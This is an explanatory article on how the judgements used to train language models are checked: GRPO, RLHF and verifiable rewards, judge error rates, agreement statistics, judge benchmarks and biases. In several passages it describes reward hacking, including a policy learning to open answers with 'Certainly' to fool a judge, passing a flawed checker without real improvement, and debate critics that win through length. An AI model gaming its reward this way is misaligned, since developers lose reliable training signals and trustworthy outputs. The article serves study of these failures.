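# Feedback verification: checking whether the judgements used to train AI models are reliable

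## How feedback trains a model, and what it means to check it

Feedback verification means checking whether the judgements used to train an AI model are correct. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants and coding agents, first learns to continue text by training on a vast body of writing. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge may be a person, another AI model or a program, and all of them make mistakes. Because the training procedure relies only on the judgement, it reinforces a wrong answer that passes as much as a right one.

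The model being trained is called the policy. Feedback is any judgement of the policy's outputs that is used to train it, whether a score, a preference between two outputs, a pass or fail, or a written critique.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, in four steps. First, the model being trained, called the policy, samples a group of different answers to a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem. Second, the source of feedback gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Third, the algorithm calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Fourth, it adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with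 a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers and the judge accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the judge accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The policy learns from differences between the rewards in a group, so a judge that gives every answer the same high reward provides no training signal but does no harm.

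The loop then repeats with a policy that the last round of verdicts has changed, so the judge soon has to assess outputs unlike those it was tested on.

### Where the judgements come from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the use of human judgements to train deep reinforcement learning agents. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. An agent needs far more judgements than people can supply, so a neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. The reward model gives each clip a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to the other, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the winner of a chess game. About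 an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious formula.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3 at OpenAI. A team of 40 contractors ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

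In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced part of the human labour with a model. An AI judge read two responses together with a written principle and chose the less harmful one. Its choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained the reward model. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers can also drop the reward model and use an AI judge's verdict directly as the reward. *Constitutional AI* also used a critic, a model that writes out the faults it finds in an output. The model criticised its own response, rewrote it to address the criticism, and was then trained on the rewritten version.

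The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker, an ordinary program that compares the final number in a solution with an answer key, or tests whether a response obeys an instruction such as a length limit. In *Tulu 3*, training used roughly 30,000 prompts, and a correct response earned a reward of 10 and any other response 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the DeepSeek-R1 model with popularizing the approach and say that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

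Where mistakes can arise depends on the source of the feedback. In RLHF, a rater may choose badly, or the reward model may generalise badly from good choices. Bai and colleagues point out that even in RLHF the reward comes from a model, not a person. For checkers, Gupta and Joshi list mistakes that can arise in the answer key, in the step that extracts the answer, in the checker or test suite itself, and through any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker.

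### Verdicts, reasons and effects on training

Checking the verdict means asking whether the judge accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones, which requires deciding what counts as correct. A right answer reached through a faulty argument is wrong if the designer wants valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi note, but correct if only the final answer matters. The same judge can have quite different error rates under the two definitions.

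A verdict can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose a critic rejects a proof because "step 3 divides by zero", when step 3 is sound and the real mistake is in step 5. The verdict is correct, but a policy that revises the proof by following the critique will change step 3 and leave the mistake in step 5. When the critique itself is used in training, someone therefore has to check whether the faults it names exist and justify the verdict. This check is called meta-verification.

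The remaining check is whether training on the feedback makes the policy better at the task. Accurate verdicts don't guarantee that it will. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained model for checking answers, classified them far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the source of reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more. They also cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but still trained better policies. To measure the effect of training directly, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, plotted the average reward from the imperfect checker, which the policy was optimising, alongside the average reward a perfect checker would have given the same outputs. When the first curve rises and the second doesn't, the policy is getting better at passing the imperfect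 checker without improving at the task. The method needs a task where a perfect checker exists, such as the decimal arithmetic they used.

### A judge and 1,000 answers

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct, and an AI judge accepts or rejects each one.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 480 | 600 |
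| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The judge rejects 40 of the 400 correct answers. These are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is 10%. It accepts 120 of the 600 wrong answers. These are false positives, and the false-positive rate is 20%. The judge is right on 840 of the 1,000 answers, so its accuracy is 84%. But 120 of the 480 answers it rewards are wrong, so a quarter of the rewards reinforce wrong answers in the policy.

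Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70

In training, J is the difference in expected reward between a correct answer and a wrong one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so J is 0.7. Since training works on differences in reward, J measures how much of the useful signal remains despite the judge's errors. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0, and one that prefers wrong answers has a negative J. Rad and colleagues show that after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J divided by that standard deviation. If the 1,000 answers all belonged to one group, the gap would be about 1.40, compared with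 2.04 under a perfect judge.

Accuracy is a poorer guide than J because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. A judge that rejected everything would be 60% accurate here but have a J of 0. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong also depends on the mix. On a harder set, with only 100 correct answers in 1,000, the same judge accepts 90 of the correct answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. J is still 0.70 and accuracy falls only to 81%, but two thirds of the rewarded answers are now wrong.

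Real sources of feedback tend to make different kinds of errors. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), AI judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. In measurements from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an AI judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. J is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The survey also includes exceptions to both tendencies.

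### Errors with the same rate and different structure

J does not measure which wrong answers are marked correct, and this matters a great deal for training. Following the definitions of Egashira and colleagues, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as the topic, the format or a particular word. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

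Three different judges could have produced the table above. The first accepts one wrong answer in five at random. The second can't follow unit conversions and accepts every wrong answer to a question that involves one. The policy can't exploit this because it doesn't choose its questions. The third accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly", as 120 of the wrong answers happened to do. The policy can learn to open every answer with that word. The judge then accepts all 1,000 answers, so its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 100% and J falls from 0.70 to 0. An audit that reported only the two error rates on the original answers would not distinguish these judges. Random errors mostly slow training down, while exploitable ones can stall or ruin it.

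*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse, which is a useful rule of thumb but understates human bias. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise in human feedback by assuming in their reward model a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. But human errors can also be systematic. In Anthropic's RLHF work before *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the policy learned to be evasive. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request.

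### The regress, and where it can stop

The table is reliable only if whoever graded the answers knew which 400 were correct. An expert grader may have made mistakes, and a stronger model used as the grader would have to be checked in the same way. The possibility that whoever checks the feedback may also err is called the regress problem.

The effect of the expert's errors depends on whether they overlap with the judge's. If the expert mislabels 5% of the answers at random, the judge looks worse than it is, with a measured J of about 0.63 instead of 0.70. That low score will probably prompt a second look. If the expert's only errors are to accept the same 120 wrong answers as the judge, the false positives vanish from the table and the measured J rises to 0.92, which makes the feedback look excellent.

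*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes the regress by representing an evaluator as the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. An evaluator's verdict can't depend on a distinction it doesn't draw, so if a correct and a wrong answer look the same to it, it must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Its output won't show the error. Finding the blind spot takes an evaluator that can separate the two answers, and that evaluator has limits too. Mahran writes about testing what models can do, and his proofs assume that an evaluator either detects a difference or doesn't, which fits real judges only loosely. Still, adding another evaluator improves the check only if it separates answers that the existing ones can't, and this consequence carries over well to feedback.

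In practice, people stop adding layers of checking when errors are rare enough, or easy enough to find, that another layer isn't worth the effort.

Feedback is most often checked against a small sample of trusted labels, which are verdicts accepted as correct because several experts have spent real time on each. Experts can still make mistakes, but a small sample lets them judge each item carefully. Trusted labels for 200 of the 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate the judge's J to within about 0.1 either way. Which items get the labels can matter as much as how many. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the policy's own most frequent answer served as the answer key, a method prone to collapse. Adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the experimenters targeted specific problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

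Another approach is to give the checker an easier task than the one being checked. In the classic example, a person who can neither perform nor program a backflip can still say which of two clips looks more like one. Likewise, confirming a fault that a critic has pointed out in a proof should be easier than searching the whole proof for faults. There is evidence that this approach has a limit. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that an AI judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on queries where a model could repair a spoiled answer only after feedback from a user than on queries where the model could repair it without help. When a model lacks the relevant information, judging an answer is not reliably easier for it than producing one, and a similar model used to check the judge may well lack that information too.

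Another way to find faults is to reward an opponent for pointing them out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a policy write solutions to mathematics problems and a critic argue against them before a weaker AI judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained by getting the judge to see errors. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the true answers for much longer than without a critic. But this method rewards the critic for persuading the judge, even when the critic is wrong. In early runs with no word limit, the critiques grew long and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of at most 150 words brought this under control.

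Feedback is most reliable when it rests on an outcome that a machine can execute or prove. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and Lean, a language for formal mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Gupta and Joshi report a method that uses the most frequent answer from the model being trained as a label only after checking it with a Lean proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained on the real answer key. But Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the original problem. The survey cites an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements so empty that proving them showed nothing and others that were impossible to prove.

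## Measuring an AI judge against trusted labels

An audit of an AI judge begins with a random sample of the current policy's outputs on the training prompts, because error rates measured on another model's answers may not carry over. Experts label each output correct or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict, which could sway them. The auditor then runs the judge on the same outputs, with exactly the prompt, rubric and settings used in training, and counts how often it agrees with the experts, how often it passes outputs they labelled wrong, and how often it fails outputs they labelled correct. Any expert mistakes also affect these counts. A second AI judge is a poor substitute for the experts because, as *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues, judges can agree with each other just by favouring the same surface features.

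### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. In the example of the 1,000 answers it is simply the judge's accuracy:

raw agreement = (360 + 480) / 1,000 = 0.84

Some of that is luck. The judge accepts 48% of the answers and the experts accept 40%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would still accept 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of the answers and both would reject 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%, so they would agree on 50.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

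κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.68

The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which two raters each choose the more common verdict 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

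The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels when both are written as ones and zeros. With TP for correct answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN for false positives and false negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

= (360 × 480 − 120 × 40) / √(480 × 400 × 600 × 520) ≈ 0.69

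Both figures are close to Youden's J, which is 0.70 for this judge, but they diverge from it when the proportion of correct answers changes. On the harder set, with only 100 correct answers, J stays the same while kappa falls to 0.40 and MCC to 0.47. A drop in kappa between two audits may therefore mean that the judge has got worse, or only that the questions have got harder. J is safer for comparing audits in which the policy had different success rates.

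The studies below use two related measures. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but also handles graded scores and more than two sets of ratings. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. It equals (1 + J) / 2, which is 0.85 here, and a judge that flips a coin would score about 0.50.

### Public benchmarks for judges

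Expert labels are expensive, so developers choosing a judge often start with a public benchmark that is already labelled. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) built one such benchmark, *JudgeBench*, by converting difficult datasets in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of responses and labelling the objectively correct response in each pair as the preferred one. When it was released, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

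*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges and reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the system must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain consists of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good judge should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The best system in the original paper, a small reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Judges have probably come much closer to the maximum score since then, as *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports scores of about 94 for Kimi K3 and Gemma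 4 31B.

Much recent training scores a response against a rubric, one criterion at a time. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests that step alone. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a real model response and a single criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. To select the items, Pan and colleagues first had four AI judges assess the material and discarded the criteria on which all four agreed immediately. The four then considered each remaining criterion separately, and the 2,034 items on which they now agreed form the easy part. Where they still disagreed, two more models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their arguments, and the 1,452 items on which these two agreed form the hard part.

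GPT-4o has a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part, where its J is only 0.12. On the hard part, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. The score for o3 may be inflated, because o3 helped to set the labels. Two people who labelled 160 of the items agreed with the benchmark on 85.0% of them (κ = 0.70), so a judge that scored far above 85% would partly be reproducing the benchmark's mistakes. The newest judges tested date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

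Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the broadest comparison of judges so far in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, made by nine providers, on JudgeBench, the original RewardBench and MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot replies with verdicts from human experts. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct response 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, against 66.7% for GPT-4o. The best judges now get nearly full marks on a test where earlier judges did little better than guessing. To keep conditions equal, the researchers suppressed most of the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models normally do, and those judges might score differently with it switched on.

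On MT-Bench the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first reply, second reply, tie), and at the one-third chance rate they use, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. Their agreement figure excludes every comparison that the human called a tie, and if kappa includes those comparisons, a judge that seldom calls a tie will have a much lower kappa. However much of the gap ties explain, the 85% figure leaves out a good deal of disagreement.

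The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three, but Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Part of this is noise, because neighbouring judges in the MT-Bench ranking of 21 differ by less than 0.01 of kappa on average. On JudgeBench, the same judges range from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which reply people liked and JudgeBench records which reply was correct. A developer who chose Llama 3.3 70B for its MT-Bench rank and used it to reward correct reasoning would have picked one of the worst judges tested for that purpose. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least one benchmark of each kind.

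### Telling similar answers apart

Developers often validate an automatic evaluator by checking that it ranks chatbots in the same order as people do. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Progress Illusion* that evaluators do well on such checks largely because the chatbots differ widely in quality. They compared eight evaluators' rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between replies from two anonymous models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

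For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a widely used evaluator that relies on an AI judge, tau was 0.869 over all pairs. When Xu and colleagues kept only pairs less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval's scale, about the size of improvement that research papers report, tau fell to 0.196. This means the evaluator ordered about 93% of all pairs correctly but only about 60% of the close ones. At the same margin, tau fell from 0.773 to 0.207 for Arena-Hard and from 0.867 to 0.076 for MixEval-Hard. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because human votes don't reliably separate near-equal systems either, and the reference ranking is less reliable for those pairs.

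Close comparisons are common in training, since the answers in a GRPO group may differ very little on a task such as essay writing. Xu and colleagues compared whole systems rather than single answers, so their figures don't apply directly to training. An auditor can get figures that do apply by sampling several answers to each prompt and measuring how well the judge ranks them. A judge may have a good J over the whole sample because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones, but GRPO removes that part of the signal when it subtracts the group's mean.

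### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A judge is reliable if it gives the same output the same verdict every time, and valid if its verdicts are right. A judge that rejects everything is perfectly reliable, but it is useless because its verdicts don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

Judges often give inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs, apart from any disagreement with trusted labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, using the same prompt and settings each time, on SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. On MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons.

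Switching off random sampling, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, removes variation between runs but did not improve validity on SummaC. Qwen 3 had a balanced accuracy of 79.4% on an average single run and 79.2% without sampling. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised it to 80.6%, and the other two models also gained about two points from voting. Random variation therefore has some use, because part of it averages out across runs, whereas a judge without sampling repeats the same mistakes every time.

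A judge may also be steady on identical inputs and change its mind over a typo in its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate this kind of instability from real differences in quality with a method from educational testing. They score the same responses with four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then fit this model to the scores:

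P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, which doesn't depend on the prompt the judge receives. Each version of the prompt has its own α, which measures how sharply the judge separates good responses from bad ones, and its own β_k, the quality above which a score of k or higher is more likely than not. A judge passes if its behaviour varies by less than 10% between versions and if more than 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimate. On ratings of dialogue from the TopicalChat dataset, only two of 35 combinations of judge and criterion met both conditions. Choi and colleagues compare a judge with human ratings only after it has passed, since disagreement with people is hard to interpret when the judge's own scores are inconsistent.

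Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second, can reduce a judge's validity even when its reliability is high. Auditors measure it by presenting each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time overall, so Norman and colleagues define the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts in which a judge picks the first position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of the judges they tested for it, at 0.992, but the worst position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192. Swapping the order reversed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts.

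Position bias does limited damage in training if the order of the answers is random, because the policy doesn't choose where its answer appears. The bias then acts much like random noise and lowers J. Developers can remove most of it by asking the judge for a verdict in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree, which doubles the number of judge calls.

### Length, self-preference and inserted faults

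The policy controls the length of its answers, so it can exploit a judge that favours long ones. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They take this as a sign that length bias has become a minor concern under a standard comparison prompt. But values that small are hard to interpret, because two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance over 2,391 comparisons. Longer answers are also sometimes better, and a correlation can't separate a bias towards length from a correct preference for those answers. Finally, the measurements come from ordinary replies, whereas in the early debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's bias towards length became obvious only after a critic had trained against it.

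A cleaner test keeps the content fixed and changes only the length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that does this by having a model write a longer and a shorter version of each response. The judge should give both versions the same score as the original. The tool also rewords responses, alters their spacing and indentation, and repeats them unchanged. Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges with about ten samples per test, which is enough to find problems but not to rank the judges. On two of their benchmarks, one of harmful content and one of student essays, the judges did worst when only the layout had changed. This is a concern for training because a policy can easily change its layout.

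Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, and *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* lists it among the documented biases of AI judges. A high win rate for the judge's own responses could mean that they are better, so the auditor needs trusted labels for responses by the judge and by other models to the same questions. The auditor then compares the judge's error rates on the two sets. If the judge accepts 35% of its own wrong answers and 20% of other models' wrong answers, the 15-point difference is evidence of self-preference. The test matters most when the policy and the judge derive from the same model, which is common in RLAIF. In GRPO, a bonus given equally to every answer in a group would cancel out, but a higher false-positive rate or a bonus for the answers closest to the judge's own style would not.

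Perturbation tests can also check whether a judge detects a real fault. The auditor inserts an error into an output known to be good and sees whether the verdict changes. This takes little extra labelling, because whoever inserted the error knows that it's there. Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks so that each broke the rubric. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edits, so the labels still took some human work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught the violation in 14 records, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught it in 11.

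A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on that test alone, so the tool also edits records to make them satisfy the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 15 of these 16 records and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12. Across both tests, the two judges have the same J of about 0.63, but Claude Opus 4.5 misses more violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often reports violations that aren't there. Inserted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than those a policy makes on its own, which is why Pan and colleagues used unaltered responses in RubricEval.

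### Circular preferences

If a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, provided the summaries have a single order of quality. An auditor can find such circles without trusted labels. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for them in the verdicts of four judges, all older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 30 news articles, a judge compared every pair among eight summaries, which gives 56 groups of three per article.

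When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups were circular, and a third to a half of the articles contained at least one circle. The second figure follows from the first, because with 56 groups per article, even a 1% rate produces about one circle for every two articles. More tellingly, the circles cluster. Most articles had none or one, but on one article 30.4% of the groups were circular for Mistral Small 3.1. That is 17 circles, when eight summaries allow at most 20 and random verdicts would produce about 14, so the judge's preferences on that article were worthless. Circles tend to appear where the summaries differ only slightly, so an auditor can use them to find the items that most need an expert.

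The absence of circles proves little. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never contradicts itself.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Once an audit has established a judge's error rates, they can correct the pass rate that the judge reports on a larger set. The judge's acceptances are the correct answers it doesn't miss plus the wrong answers it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

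Collecting the terms gives observed rate = false-positive rate + true rate × J, and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / J

The judge in the example accepts 48% of the answers, so the formula gives a true rate of (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40. On the harder set it accepts 27%, which gives (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.10. Both results are correct. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

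Dividing by J magnifies any error in the observed rate. With a J of 0.70, a sampling error of one point becomes 1.4 points, and with GPT-4o's J of 0.12 on the hard part of RubricEval it would become more than 8. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the policy learns the "Certainly" trick and gets all 1,000 answers through, the formula returns (1.00 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 1.14, a pass rate of 114%. An auditor can tell from this impossible result that the error rates are out of date, but if the policy had only partly learned the trick, the formula would return a plausible but wrong pass rate.

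Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids carrying error rates over from an earlier audit. The auditor runs the judge on a large set of answers and obtains trusted labels for a small random sample of that same set. The estimate is the judge's average over the large set, plus a correction from the labelled sample:

estimate = average verdict of the judge on all answers + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

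Suppose the judge accepts 48% of 10,000 new answers, and experts label 200 of them. If the judge accepts 96 of those 200 and the experts accept only 80, the correction is −16/200, or −0.08, and the estimate is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40. The 200 expert labels alone would give the same estimate, but using the judge as well makes it more precise. With error rates like those in the example, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points with the judge and 3.5 without it. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 300 expert labels.

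As long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the whole, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it less precise. A judge whose verdicts were unrelated to correctness would raise the standard error to about 5 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. A later refinement multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight estimated from the data. The weight is close to 0 for a useless judge and larger for a good one. For the judge in the example, this would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

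### Warnings on single verdicts

Corrected averages are good for tracking a policy's progress, but training rewards answers one at a time, and a correct average doesn't show which 120 of the 480 accepted answers are wrong. Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each score. Gupta and Kumar applied it to judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5. They calculated how far the judge was off on each summary in a calibration set with human scores. To cover the human score 90% of the time, they chose a margin q so that about 90% of these errors were no larger than q. For a new summary, the conformal set contains every score within q of the judge's score.

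If q is 1 and the judge gives a 4, the set is {3, 4, 5}. The human score will fall inside such sets at least 90% of the time, whatever model the judge runs on, as long as the new summaries resemble the calibration set. Summaries from a policy that has changed during training may well not resemble it. The 90% is an average over all summaries, so coverage can be much lower on hard ones.

On average, the sets contained about 3 of the 5 possible scores for relevance, about 3.9 for coherence, and about 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency. A set that contains nearly every score gives almost no information about the summary. The criterion being scored made more difference than which of the four models was the judge.

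Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of the set to decide whether to accept the judge's verdict. They would accept it if the set has one or two scores and consider human review if it has all five. They support this with a correlation of 0.576 between width and the judge's actual error, pooled over all judges and criteria. Most of that correlation seems to come from differences between criteria, since within a single criterion it ranges from −0.01 for relevance to 0.34 for consistency. It is weaker there because the margin q is fixed for each judge and criterion, so the width changes only when the end of the scale cuts off the set. If q is 2, a judge's score of 3 always gives a set of all five scores, and a score of 5 always gives a set of three. Two summaries with the same score therefore get the same width, even if one is easy to judge and the other nearly impossible.

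A more useful warning would set a separate margin for each item. The margin could depend on how often the judge's verdict changes over repeated runs, or on whether its preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Both methods would send doubtful items to an expert, but they would miss errors that the judge makes consistently and confidently.

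## Checking feedback from people

The trusted labels used to audit an AI judge usually come from people, because a reply is helpful if its readers find it helpful, and no answer key records that in advance. When a question has a definite answer, an expert with enough time can check it by running the code or looking up the source. But most human feedback comes from people who work faster and know less. Some click through without reading. Others read carefully but lack the knowledge or time to find the fault, or trust an answer because it sounds confident and looks well organised. Even careful, competent raters may disagree because they want different things from a reply.

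Adding a second rater exposes carelessness, but it can also make a difference of taste look like a mistake.

### How often raters agree

Two people who compare the same pair of replies typically agree 60% to 80% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among human raters on 300 samples and gives a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. If both verdicts are equally common, 80% agreement is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.6. AI models that labelled the same samples agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this may only be because they share biases.

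For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual verdicts behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined verdicts. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of replies, raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of about 10,000 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, with three to five raters per pair, the figure was 24%. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

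People disagree with each other partly because they are inconsistent themselves. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters scored some questions twice, and their two scores matched 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The weighted kappa between different raters was 0.59. People can hardly agree with each other much better than with themselves, so most of the disagreement in that study could come from inconsistency rather than different views.

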